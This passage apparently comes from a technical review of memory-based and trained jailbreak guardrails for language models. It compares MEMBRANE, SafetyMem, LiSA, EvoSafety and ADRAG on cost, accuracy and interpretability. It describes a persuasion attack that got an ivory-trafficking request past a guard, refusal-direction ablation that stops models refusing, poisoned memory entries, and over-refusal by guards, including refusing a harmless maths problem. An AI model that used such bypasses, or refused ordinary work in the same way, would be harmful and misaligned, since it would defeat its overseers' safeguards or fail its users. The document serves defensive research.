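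Writing 500 tokens of reasoning would therefore delay an answer by more than ten seconds on this GPU, whether a safety-trained model or a separate guard writes them. The delay would be only a small fraction of a second if the 500 tokens were added to the prompt instead.

A busy service can reduce the GPU time per request by batching, which means processing several requests together. The GPU reads the weights once to produce the next token for every request in the batch. Measurements taken with one request at a time show how long a user would wait on an otherwise idle machine, but they overstate the GPU time each request needs on a busy one.

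### MEMBRANE's relevance check

Choi and colleagues measured the time each defence adds to a request, running one request at a time. The table shows their averages on HarmBench, and the last column gives the added time per output token. SelfDefend is a guard that makes one short call to a language model to ask whether a prompt is harmful.

| Defence | F1 | Seconds | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Milliseconds per output token |
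|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 59.6% | 0.90 | 1 | 220 | 37 | 24 |
| MEMBRANE without relevance check | 91.7% | 2.33 | 1 | 2,299 | 83 | 28 |
| RAD | 77.1% | 6.31 | 11 | 4,457 | 309 | 20 |
| MEMBRANE | 93.4% | 12.89 | 2 | 6,390 | 505 | 26 |
| SmoothLLM | 21.3% | 156.93 | 10 | 1,775 | 6,484 | 24 |

The number of output tokens predicts a defence's delay much better than the number of calls, which the researchers say limits speed. RAD makes eleven calls in half the time that MEMBRANE takes to make two. All five defences take between 20 and 28 milliseconds per output token, close to the minimum set by the GPU's memory, although their prompts differ in length by a factor of nearly 30. Self-Reminder, which the table leaves out, does not fit this pattern. It produced 487 output tokens in 1.32 seconds, probably because those tokens were the protected model's own answer and the researchers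 did not count most of the time spent generating it.

MEMBRANE processes 6,895 tokens per request, more than any other defence in the comparison except SmoothLLM. The relevance check, in which a language model labels the retrieved entries, accounts for 64% of the input tokens, 84% of the output tokens, and 10.56 of the 12.89 seconds per request. The model writes about 28 tokens for each of the 15 entries, so returning only the labels might remove much of the delay.

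Removing the check lowers F1 on HarmBench by 1.7 points. The share of harmful prompts that get through rises from 9.1% to 12.7%, while the share of benign prompts refused falls slightly, from 3.5% to 2.6%. For a chat service, the check's modest reduction in missed attacks does not seem to justify ten extra seconds per message.

The check is easier to justify for agents. On AgentHarm it raises the delay from 2.43 to 14.59 seconds, but it reduces both kinds of error and adds 3.6 points of F1. MEMBRANE judges a task once, before the agent starts, and users may not notice a 15-second delay at the start of a task that takes several minutes. Two of the other agent guards, TrustAgent and AGrail, were slower, at 18.22 and 25.22 seconds.

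The relative slowdown also depends on the protected model. Qwen3-8B needs about 12 seconds to write a 500-token answer on the same GPU, so the complete version of MEMBRANE roughly doubles the total time, while the version without the relevance check adds about a fifth. The same guard would add proportionally less time to a much larger model. Choi and colleagues put the API cost of each request at zero because all the models run on local hardware, but an operator still has to pay for that hardware.

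### What classifiers add

The MEMBRANE cost comparison does not include a fine-tuned classifier. The closest substitute is *SoK*, which measured how much longer Llama-3-8B-Instruct took to respond with each of several guards. *SoK* used the guards' released weights and did not retrain the protected model. It ran the tests on an H800 GPU, which is much faster than the A6000 used for MEMBRANE, so the two sets of times are not directly comparable.

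On benign prompts, the original Llama Guard added a negligible delay, and most of the other guards added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner was among the slowest, adding up to about 2.5 seconds, because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The extra time added little protection in this test. When the guards checked prompts, the average attack success rate over nine attacks was 13.5% with GuardReasoner, 14.3% with WildGuard and 22.7% with Llama Guard, compared with 23.7% without a guard.

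A guard that checks the prompt can even save time, because the protected model never runs on blocked requests, but the model has already run by the time a guard checks the finished answer. In *SoK*, the same classifier always caused a longer delay when it checked answers than when it checked prompts.

However, the delay a defence adds is not a reliable measure of how much computing it uses. *SoK* also found negligible added delay for SelfDefend, although the check took 0.90 seconds in Choi and colleagues' tests. SelfDefend can run at the same time as the protected model, so the user hardly waits for it, but the check still occupies a GPU.

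A separate guard also needs GPU memory. *SoK* found that GuardReasoner used the most, while WildGuard used around 60% as much and Llama Guard between a quarter and a third as much. All three have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their weights need similar amounts of space. The differences probably come mainly from how the software reserved memory for each guard.

Anthropic's figures show how much a developer can save by redesigning a classifier system. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers at 23.7% of the cost of running the protected model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system needs only 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor. This does not mean that it adds 3.5% to the cost of the protected model. If the predecessor's overhead was still 23.7%, the new overhead would be

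0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

This is a rough figure, because the two papers cover different protected models and the overhead may have changed between them.

Most of the saving comes from checking exchanges in two stages. The average cost per request is

c_r = c_probe + q·c_classifier

where q is the share of exchanges that the probe sends to the larger classifier. The probe costs almost nothing because it reuses the protected model's activations, and q was about 5.5% on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that this system was also the most robust of those they compared, so the saving did not come at the expense of safety.

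### SafetyMem and LiSA

Wang and colleagues report much smaller delays for SafetyMem than Choi and colleagues do for MEMBRANE. With LLaMA3-8B, SafetyMem raised the average time per prompt from 1.43 seconds without a defence to 2.06 seconds (44%) on the standard attacks, and from 1.45 to 2.75 seconds (90%) on the harder prompts from WildJailbreak. Across all the models, it added between 0.55 and 0.70 seconds on the standard attacks and between 1.04 and 1.44 seconds on the harder prompts.

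These averages cover only jailbreak prompts. When SafetyMem blocks an attack, it can save the time the protected model would have spent answering. On a harmless request, the user waits for both the analysis and the answer, so the delay for ordinary traffic could be longer.

The times reported for SafetyMem and MEMBRANE come from separate studies and do not show that SafetyMem is faster. Both studies timed SmoothLLM, which took 6.72 seconds with LLaMA3-8B in Wang and colleagues' tests and 156.93 seconds in Choi and colleagues'. This 23-fold difference for the same method suggests that hardware, answer length and settings matter more here than the choice of defence. Wang and colleagues found SafetyMem faster than all six rival defences in their own tests, including G4D, which took 6.08 seconds.

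Kim and colleagues compared adding a memory to a small guard with replacing it with a larger model. They plotted the F1 of several guards against their average delay, relative to Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Larger models without a memory were more accurate but slower. LiSA, running on the small model, achieved a better combination of accuracy and speed than the larger models. Synapse and ReasoningBank also improved the trade-off, but AGrail's checklist didn't raise F1 enough to justify the delay it added.

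The test somewhat favours memory. Many of its cases depend on local privacy rules, and the larger models received no reports of earlier mistakes. A larger model cannot work out an organisation's preferences through better reasoning alone. The comparison also omits a small guard fine-tuned on the same reports, which would be a more natural baseline for LiSA.

LiSA limits the computation for each request by retrieving at most five similar cases, two local rules and two broad policies. The guard must indicate whether each retrieved item applies before it gives a decision, which adds output tokens. If LiSA finds no local rule and no broad policy with enough evidence, it uses the original guard prompt.

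Updating the guard's memory takes little computation. Turning a reported mistake into policies takes an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens. If the guard uses the resulting policies in 100 later decisions, this comes to about 4 input tokens and 23 output tokens per decision. Merging policies and rebuilding local rules needs no further text generation, so the computation needed for an update depends mainly on the number of new reports rather than the size of the memory.

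An operator could save a little more by using a smaller model to write the policies, but the loss in performance would outweigh the saving. LiSA's final F1 was 96.2% when Gemini-3.1-pro wrote the policies, 94.1% with Gemini-3-flash and 91.5% with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The policy writer runs only after mistakes, and the guard then uses its policies many times, so it makes sense to use a more expensive model for the writer than for the guard.

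### One million requests

Processing one million requests one at a time would take the complete MEMBRANE system about 3,580 hours, equivalent to five GPUs running for a month. The relevance check accounts for about 2,930 of those hours, at 10.56 seconds per request. Without the check, the system would take about 650 hours.

If 1% of those requests were attacks like the ones in the HarmBench tests, the relevance check would stop about 360 attacks that would otherwise get through, using roughly eight hours of processing per attack stopped. At the measured error rates, it would also cause about 8,900 more refusals of legitimate requests.

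The main alternative is to retrain a guard on new attacks. LoRA, the method that Choi and colleagues used for their fine-tuned guards, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much narrower matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting in the MEMBRANE study, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training changes only about 131,000 numbers, 0.8% as many. This greatly reduces the memory needed for training but does not reduce computation by the same factor, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

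Class-RAG reports training an 8-billion-parameter guard in less than 3.5 GPU hours. This is only a rough guide, because the training ran on different hardware and may not have used LoRA, but a small LoRA update should not normally take much longer. At 3.5 GPU hours per update, the relevance check for one million requests uses as much GPU time as about 840 rounds of retraining. If batching made serving ten times as efficient, the check would take about 293 GPU hours, or as much as 84 rounds.

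### When retraining becomes cheaper

A fairer comparison also counts what the retrained guard costs on each request. If the two defences cost about the same to build, the memory is cheaper overall as long as

N/U < (c_u,guard − c_u,memory) / (c_r,memory − c_r,guard)

N/U is the average number of requests between updates. The top of the fraction is the computation the operator saves on each update by not retraining, and the bottom is the extra computation each request needs with the memory instead of the retrained guard.

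SelfDefend's 0.90 seconds is a reasonable estimate for the retrained guard, since it also makes one short model call. Compared with this, the complete version of MEMBRANE adds 11.99 seconds per request and the version without the relevance check adds 1.43. A memory update takes little enough computing to ignore here. With 3.5 hours of training, the break-even point for the complete version is

12,600 seconds / 11.99 seconds ≈ 1,050 requests

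Retraining also requires regression tests, which check that the new guard still handles older attacks and ordinary requests correctly. Running 10,000 test prompts at 0.90 seconds each would take another 2.5 hours. The next table shows how the break-even point changes with these assumptions. In the table, batching makes serving and testing ten times as efficient but leaves the training time unchanged.

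| Costs included | Complete MEMBRANE | Without relevance check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,050 requests | 8,800 requests |
| Training and tests | 1,800 requests | 15,100 requests |
| Training and tests, with batching | 11,300 requests | 94,400 requests |

Above these volumes, avoiding retraining no longer saves computing. A service with one million requests a month that updates its guard weekly handles about 230,000 requests between updates, so retraining would use less computing than either version of MEMBRANE. If it updated the guard daily, it would handle about 33,000 requests between updates. With batching, the version without the relevance check would then use less computing than retraining, but the complete version would still use more.

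Counting tokens gives a similar result without relying on the timings. With LoRA, training on a token takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing it. An update that goes three times through 12,000 prompts of 500 tokens each (about as many prompts as in the *Rapid Response* experiments) would therefore take about as much arithmetic as processing 36 million tokens. The relevance check processes about 4,500 tokens per request, so it uses that much arithmetic after about 8,000 requests.

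### Labelling, testing and redeployment

Retraining a guardrail classifier often costs more in staff time than in GPU time. People have to collect and label examples, investigate any tests the new classifier fails, and replace the old one without interrupting the service.

If each round of retraining needs 40 more hours of staff time than a memory update, at $100 an hour, the extra staff time costs $4,000. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, the training and tests cost less than $10. With batching, the break-even point then rises to about 12 million requests between updates for the complete version of MEMBRANE and about 100 million for the version without the relevance check. These prices are illustrative, but they show why a memory can save money even when it uses far more computing than retraining.

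Only the difference in staff time counts, and it may be smaller than 40 hours, since people also have to find a memory's failures and test its new entries. A team could also retrain a guard with much less work if it generated training examples with a language model and automated its tests. If the difference were four hours, the break-even points would fall to about 1.2 million and 10 million requests.

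Retraining the protected model requires broader testing after each update, but adds no computing when the model serves a request. For a developer serving billions of requests, even an expensive round of safety training could cost less than running a small check on every request.

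## Interpretability

Readable memory entries save staff time only if people can find and safely fix mistakes in them. Researchers often call memory-based defences interpretable, a word that covers three separate properties. Stored knowledge is readable if a person can understand it. A decision is traceable if someone can identify which part of that knowledge produced it. The knowledge is locally correctable if someone can change that part without altering unrelated decisions.

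Choi and colleagues claim three properties for MEMBRANE: people can read its entries, people can delete them, and each entry has only local effects. A bad weight update, by contrast, is spread across numbers that nobody can read. This contrast is a strong argument for readability but a weaker one for the other two properties. A language model still has to interpret each entry, and that model is as opaque as any other. The guard may also receive an entry and refuse the request for a different reason.

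| Where the knowledge sits | Readable? | Traceable? | Locally correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entry (MEMBRANE) | Yes | To a few retrieved entries | Mostly, by editing or deleting the entry |
| Bank of activations (MAAG) | No | Yes for the first label, not for the final one | Partly, by removing vectors |
| Classifier with a category label (Llama Guard) | Only the category list | To a category | No, since a change to the list affects every request |
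| Classifier that writes reasoning (GuardReasoner) | Only the reasoning | Uncertain | No, it needs retraining |
| Safety-trained weights | No | Partly, with probes | No, it needs retraining |

People cannot read MAAG's activations, but its first step is the easiest of all to trace. The preliminary label depends on two cosine similarities, so an operator can remove a vector, recalculate the averages and see exactly how the scores change. This calculation does not show what the prompt and the stored attack have in common, and it does not fully explain the final decision, because two agents then review the label. Leng and colleagues instruct the checking agent to prefer refusal when it is unsure whether a prompt is a jailbreak, so MAAG can refuse a prompt for reasons unrelated to its memory.

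Llama Guard's category label identifies the rule the classifier applied, but not the words that led to the decision. An operator can check the label by removing that category from the list and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### The ivory-trafficking entry

MEMBRANE's ivory example began with a HarmBench request for the best places in South Africa to sell elephant ivory without getting caught. The PAP attack rewrote it as a question from a researcher who wanted to study weaknesses in law enforcement and support anti-poaching work. The guard admitted the prompt, on the stated grounds that it concerned academic research and did not explicitly encourage illegal activity. The system then wrote a new entry, whose main fields are paraphrased here:

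| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Persuasion: S2 Non-Violent Crimes |
| Warning signs | Claimed expertise, academic framing, interest in weak law enforcement |
| Information sought | Locations and hidden channels for selling ivory |
| Condition for blocking | Persuasive framing that asks for operational detail about illegal activities |
| Exception | Finding places to view and photograph elephants legally |

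Anyone can see from this entry how the attack worked and where the entry is weak. The blocking condition covers every kind of crime, but the exception covers only wildlife tourism, so it would not apply to a criminologist's question about how smugglers launder money. An auditor could add an exception for questions that ask how an illegal trade works but not where to sell or how to avoid detection. Nobody could diagnose the problem like this by reading a classifier's weights.

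However, the blocking condition also applies to crimes that don't involve ivory, so the correction's new exception could let through a disguised request about stolen antiquities. The edit would also change the entry's vector, which could affect which requests retrieve it. Even a one-line correction would therefore need testing on older prompts.

The harm label, "S2 Non-Violent Crimes", is imprecise because it would fit tax fraud equally well. Choi and colleagues point out that a poor label does not change which entry the search finds, because the search does not use the labels. But the relevance check receives the entry's title, which contains the label, so a wrong label could still affect that check. In another of their examples, the model that writes entries used the label "S13 Misinformation", which is not in the guard's policy. An operator who counted entries by label to find gaps in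 the store could get misleading totals.

### The deletion test

The most direct way to find out whether an entry caused a refusal is to delete it and run the request again. For a request x, a store M and an entry m, the test compares

G(x | M) with G(x | M without m)

If the guard refuses a request with a memory entry in place and admits the same request without it, the entry caused the refusal. The published ivory example does not include this comparison because it ends when the system stores the entry. The guard admitted the prompt before the entry existed, but a proper test would also run the prompt with the entry in place and the rest of the store unchanged.

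An operator can test how a retrieved entry affects the guard's decision by removing it from the store and repeating the search, or by removing it only from the guard's prompt. Repeating the search shows what would happen if the entry were deleted, including any effect of another entry that the search returns in its place. Changing only the prompt isolates the effect of the removed entry.

The test can miss a cause when entries overlap. Suppose the ivory entry and an older persuasion entry are each enough to make the guard refuse:

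| Entries the guard receives | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Both | Refuse |
| Ivory entry only | Refuse |
| Older entry only | Refuse |
| Neither | Admit |

MEMBRANE rejects near-duplicates, but entries with different wording can still have the same effect. If two such entries are retrieved, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both would look irrelevant even though the guard admits the prompt when both are deleted. Testing every combination of five retrieved entries would take 2⁵ = 32 runs.

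The deletion test can also overstate the effect of an entry's content, because any warning about attacks might make a guard more suspicious. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found a similar effect with guards that predict the consequences of an agent's planned action and give the agent that prediction as feedback. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the feedback with irrelevant content raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered the task-completion score by 10.49. The deletion test therefore needs a placebo, such as an unrelated entry of the same length. If the guard still refuses with the placebo, the original entry's content was probably not the reason.

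Repeated runs are also needed if the guard's output varies randomly. Even then, a changed verdict shows only that the entry mattered for one request, not how the model interpreted the entry or whether the refusal was right.

There is good evidence that the text of MEMBRANE's entries affects its decisions overall. Choi and colleagues removed the conditions for blocking and allowing requests from the entries and reran the benchmarks. On AgentHarm, the false refusal rate rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while the attack success rate fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. The guard evidently used these conditions, especially to recognise harmless tasks. The poisoning tests support this, since entries written to cause false refusals did cause them. These results are averages over many requests, so an operator would still need a deletion test to explain a particular refusal.

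### Auditing a growing store

A full MEMBRANE store is small enough for one person to read. The relevance check uses about 4,100 input tokens to judge 15 entries, so each entry is at most about 270 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The maximum of 200 entries is about 40,000 words, the length of a short book. Checking how the entries interact is much harder, because 200 entries form 19,900 pairs.

The number of deletion tests grows with the number of decisions under review, not with the size of the store. If each of 1,000 refusals involved five entries, removing one entry at a time would take 5,000 runs. Choi and colleagues measured 2.33 seconds per run without the relevance check, so the tests would take a little over three hours on one GPU. An operator could therefore automate them and have people read only the entries that caused doubtful refusals.

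Larger stores are impractical to read in full. Safety Context Retrieval starts with 50,000 examples, which would take about 139 hours to check at ten seconds each. SafetyMem includes all its rules in every analysis, so a record of what it retrieved cannot narrow down which rule was responsible for a decision.

Auditors also need old versions of the store, because MEMBRANE overwrites an entry's text when it updates the entry and keeps no copy of entries it deletes. If a user complains about a refusal from last month, the entry behind it may since have been changed or deleted. The operator would need to keep dated copies of the store and a log of which entries reached the guard with each request.

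### Does written reasoning explain the verdict?

A guard can also output an explanation of its decision, but the explanation may not describe what caused the decision. MEMBRANE's guard must give its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. In the ivory case, the reason largely repeated the attacker's cover story. An operator can learn from this which story the guard accepted, but not why it did.

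GuardReasoner writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning could affect the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested this on guards of this kind with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. When a guard wrote new reasoning several times for each text, the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of texts. Na also trained a linear probe to recognise the guard's verdict from its activations at the moment it gave the verdict. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both at that moment and early in the reasoning.

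Na concludes that these guards mostly decide first and justify the decision afterwards. The probe results support this, but the repeated runs are weaker evidence, because sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict most of the time. A stronger test would give the guard an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether its decision changed. Na's clearest result is that reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, since the same 1-billion-parameter model with the same training data had an average F1 of 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it. Na still considers written reasoning useful for audits, and suggests generating it only when someone asks for an explanation.

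A guard's reasoning can contradict its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that label a text safe after their reasoning identifies a harmful aim, and others that block a text after their reasoning finds it acceptable. Training on examples whose reasoning followed the policy and supported the verdict reduced both kinds of error. This makes the explanations more consistent but does not prove that the reasoning causes the verdict, because a guard could produce a verdict first and then generate reasons that fit it.

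Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their guard, ARBITER, writes a case for treating a prompt as safe, a case for treating it as unsafe, and a short comparison of the two before it decides. Two annotators checked 200 examples and found that the comparison agreed with the final verdict about 85% of the time. In the other 30 or so cases, an operator who relied on the reasoning would have misunderstood the decision. Some of these comparisons may have stopped before reaching a conclusion, since the researchers limited each one to 40 tokens.

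ARBITER also lists the words that made a prompt unsafe, which allows another kind of deletion test. Islam and colleagues removed the listed phrases from prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged and measured the change in the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. They conclude that the guard relies on these phrases. The test is better evidence than a plausible explanation, but deleting words such as "without getting caught" also makes the request less harmful, so the probability should fall for any competent guard, whatever its original verdict was based on. The test also leaves out false refusals, the decisions operators most need to understand.

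Some newer guards reason in activations instead of text, which makes them faster but leaves less to inspect. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) presents a guard that learns from written explanations but does not produce them in use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that can produce an explanation when an operator asks. Its explanations have a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89 to those of ARBITER, the guard it learned from, but this does not show that they describe the new guard's own decisions.

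### Probes and refusal directions

Safety-trained models have no entries to delete, but researchers can study their activations. For example, Zhang and colleagues' probe detected harmful answers that the models kept writing. A probe can therefore show that a model has information about harm without showing that the model uses it.

Changing the activations gives better evidence of cause. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The difference gives a direction r. If r has length 1, the following operation removes it from an activation vector h:

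h′ = h − (h · r)r

For example, removing the component of h = (3, 4) along r = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). Removing the refusal direction largely stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later identified several independent directions that control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This second finding fits the results from Zhang and colleagues' probe.

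Guard classifiers have similar internal structure. Na found that a single direction in a small guard's activations separated harmful from harmless texts with an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a random harmful text scored above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. *ConsisGuard* identifies the parts of a guard most involved in writing its reasoning and those most involved in giving its verdict. The relationship between these two sets of parts was more abnormal when the reasoning and verdict were less consistent.

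These methods make trained weights partly traceable, but they explain a model's general tendency to refuse better than they explain any single refusal. They also offer no simple way to correct one mistake. An operator could weaken a refusal direction to stop a model from refusing a question about ivory markets, but this would probably also make the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Evidence from people who use the defences

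No published user study or independent audit appears to have measured whether operators can understand and correct these defences. Islam and colleagues' annotators judged whether the reasoning was consistent, but did not use it to find or fix mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe SafetyMem as interpretable, but they measured only attack success, false refusals and processing time. The claim that memory-based defences are easier to interpret is therefore based mainly on their design.

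A useful study would give operators a set of wrong decisions from a memory-based guard and from a classifier with the same accuracy. It would measure how often they found the cause of an error, how long they took to correct it, and how many other decisions the correction changed. Operators working on the classifier should be allowed to retrain it, because they may be able to fix a mistake they can't explain.

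## Defences that combine a memory with training

A guard can combine a memory with training, as Class-RAG does, but researchers usually test the two against each other. Choi and colleagues, for example, compared a memory with a separate fine-tuned guard. If a memory still helps a guard that training has already improved, the two methods are complements more than alternatives.

### EvoSafety

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present EvoSafety in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. EvoSafety trains a separate defence model, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, to write a one-sentence safety prefix for each request. The protected model's weights do not change.

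When a request arrives, the system works in three steps:

1. An embedding model finds the two past attacks in a memory bank that most resemble the request.
2. The defence model reads the request and the two attacks, and writes the prefix.
3. In "Steer" mode, the protected model receives the prefix followed by the request. In "Guard" mode, the system blocks the request if the prefix is a warning, which it can tell from the opening words.

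Steer mode uses all three families, because the prefix works only if the protected model's safety training makes it act on the warning. In one published example, a user asked for a film script about getting a bomb through airport security. EvoSafety wrote a prefix that compared the request to known role-play attacks and called for a refusal, and the protected model refused. A version trained without a memory wrote a prefix asking for a fictional scenario that respects security rules, and the protected model wrote a heist script.

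The bank holds only attacks, which at first led the small defence model to refuse harmless requests. Before training, it refused to answer a sum about buying notebooks for three children because its input also included two unrelated jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B handled the same input correctly, so the researchers fine-tuned the small model on prefixes written by the larger one. EvoSafety thus addresses the problem by training the model that uses the entries, whereas MEMBRANE stores exceptions in the entries themselves.

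Reinforcement learning comes next. The defence model writes 16 prefixes for each request, the protected model answers with each one, and training makes the prefixes with above-average rewards more likely. For a harmful request, a guardrail classifier called Qwen3Guard judges the protected model's response y. The reward is 1 if the response is safe, 0.5 if it is controversial and 0 if it is unsafe. For a benign request, which is a mathematics problem, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

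R = 0.8 + 0.2 · max(0, 1 − |y| / L_max)

where |y| is the length of the response and L_max is the maximum length allowed. A correct answer that uses a quarter of the maximum earns 0.95.

The benign problems are necessary because a defence model rewarded only for safe responses learned to call for a refusal every time, even for a problem about children following an ice cream truck. The length term is needed because the researchers chose problems that a model had solved in all 16 attempts, so almost every prefix would otherwise earn the same reward. In alternating rounds, a second model learns to write attacks, and the successful ones are added to the bank.

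### What the memory adds after training

Zhang and colleagues tested EvoSafety on HarmBench prompts that had already succeeded against the unprotected models, so ASR with no defence is 100% by design. The table gives average ASRs for three protected models with 4, 8 and 70 billion parameters. TriPlay-RL, a rival method, stores its safety knowledge in trained weights. "Added entries" means the researchers put more attacks in the bank without changing any weights.

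| Defence | Jailbreak-R1 ("unseen") | Attacks used in training | EvoSafety's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Context Retrieval | 34.3% | 18.3% | 25.7% |
| TriPlay-RL | 26.1% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| EvoSafety, Steer | 18.1% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| EvoSafety, Steer, added entries | 12.2% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.9% | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 22.8% | 20.5% | 0.2% |
| EvoSafety, Guard | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
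| EvoSafety, Guard, added entries | 0.02% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the classifiers and Guard mode, ASR counts admitted prompts. For the other defences, it counts harmful responses.

Adding entries after training shows what the memory contributes without further training. In Steer mode, the added entries lowered the average ASR across all nine conditions from 11.6% to 9.2%. Most of the reduction was on Jailbreak-R1, where ASR fell from 14.8% to 4.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model but only from 21.7% to 19.9% for the largest one. On attacks used in training, the added entries made almost no difference, and two of the three models did slightly worse.

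Even this modest gain may be overstated. The researchers describe the new entries as the "current adversarial prompts", which could mean the test prompts themselves. In real use, a memory would have to recognise a new prompt from earlier examples of the same attack.

The memory made a larger difference when the researchers retrained the system without it. On attacks used in training, the average ASR was 12.8% without the memory and 6.5% with it. So the trained defence model and the protected model's own refusals stopped most of these attacks, and the memory roughly halved the number that still succeeded.

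The researchers label Jailbreak-R1 "unseen" in the column heading because they did not use it in reinforcement learning, but they had used it to generate the attacks for the earlier fine-tuning. A better test uses a separate collection of attacks, including PAP, TAP and FlipAttack, that they held out of the initial training. EvoSafety also did well against these attacks, with an average ASR of 7.4% in Steer mode and 0.7% in Guard mode.

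The evidence on false refusals is much weaker. Guard mode refused no GSM8K problems and 3 of 570 MMLU questions, while Llama Guard 3 refused none from either dataset. But the defence model had trained on other questions from both datasets, and few of the test questions look dangerous. Without results on a set like OR-Bench-Hard, it is impossible to know whether EvoSafety achieves its near-perfect detection partly by refusing sensitive but harmless questions.

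Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged the responses in the Steer tests, so the defence model may have learned to satisfy that judge. The researchers measured PAP's average success rate against undefended models as 58.1% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 37.9% with GPT-4.1. They report no results from a second judge for the defence.

The defence model's reported delay is about 2.5 milliseconds per prompt on an H100 GPU, which is probably too low for generating a whole sentence. The model's weights take up about 6 gigabytes, and an H100 needs nearly 2 milliseconds to read them for each token, so a 30-token prefix should take over 50 milliseconds. That delay is still short compared with the time most models need to answer.

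### ADRAG

ADRAG, a system from Apple, applies the same combination to a much smaller guard. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) first train a "teacher" with 395 million parameters to label a query as safe or unsafe with the help of similar labelled queries retrieved from a store. In their example, a user asks a music service for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", which looks like a sign of self-harm unless the guard has context showing that it is a song title.

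Retrieved examples can also mislead a guard. A harmless remark about disliking the colour black could retrieve a racist sentence with similar wording. The researchers therefore add a second term to the training loss:

L = L_train + λ L_adv

L_train measures the teacher's errors with normal retrieved examples, and L_adv measures them with bad ones, such as contradictory examples written by another model or examples only loosely related to the query. The weight λ sets how much L_adv counts.

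The researchers then distil the teacher into a "student" with 149 million parameters. Both models receive the same query and retrieved examples, and training minimises the KL divergence between their probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". The student's average F1 was 82.1%, compared with 79.2% for a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

The next table shows the published F1 scores, averaged over the eight datasets that the researchers class as outside the training data. F1 here combines the scores for safe and unsafe queries, weighted by how common each is. The last column shows the time within which a guard handled 99% of queries, excluding search time.

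| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRAG student | 149 million | 84.9% | 3.07 |
| ADRAG teacher | 395 million | 86.1% | 4.43 |
| Same model as teacher, no retrieval | 395 million | 84.2% | 4.43 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.2% | 50.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.5% | 50.70 |

ADRAG's student scored within about a point of WildGuard with roughly a fiftieth of the parameters. Distillation shrank the model that reads the examples but did not move the examples into the weights, so the student still searches the store for every query. The search takes up to about 2 milliseconds, out of a total of around 5.

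Most of ADRAG's accuracy comes from ordinary training, since the 395-million-parameter model scored 84.2% without retrieving anything. A separate experiment, with training on WildJailbreak alone, shows why the model needs to be trained to use the memory. Average F1 was 55.7% without retrieval, 56.3% with it, and 60.0% when training also included misleading examples. On Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, 71% of the retrieved examples had the opposite label to the query. Simple retrieval lowered F1 there from 52.8% to 47.1%, and training with misleading examples raised it to 51.6%. The version trained with misleading examples also accepted less similar examples, so it retrieved something for far more queries, which may explain part of the improvement.

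The comparison with larger classifiers gives ADRAG an advantage, because its store contained examples from the training portion of each test dataset, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had no such help. ADRAG is also designed to add user reports to its store during service, but Guo and colleagues leave dynamic memory updates to future work.

### Memory first, training later

A memory could defend against a new attack at once, and a later training run could then build that defence into the model's weights. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose this arrangement for deployed language models in general. New information would first go into an external memory, where an operator can correct or delete it. Only patterns that prove stable would enter the weights, after regression tests. The operator would also control who can write to the memory and how long entries last, and would track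 where entries came from. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. *R²AI* (2025) proposes a similar split between a fast safety filter that developers update often and a slower model that holds the lasting knowledge.

Applied to jailbreaks, the proposal has several steps, and the evidence covers only some of them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Store the first failures and use them at once | MEMBRANE's live streams |
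| Generate variants and retrain the guard | Rapid Response and SESG, both without a memory |
| Keep the protection against older attacks | SESG and AdaptiveGuard, both without a memory |
| Train the guard on the memory's own entries | Proposal only |
| Delete those entries and check that the guard still blocks the attack | Proposal only |

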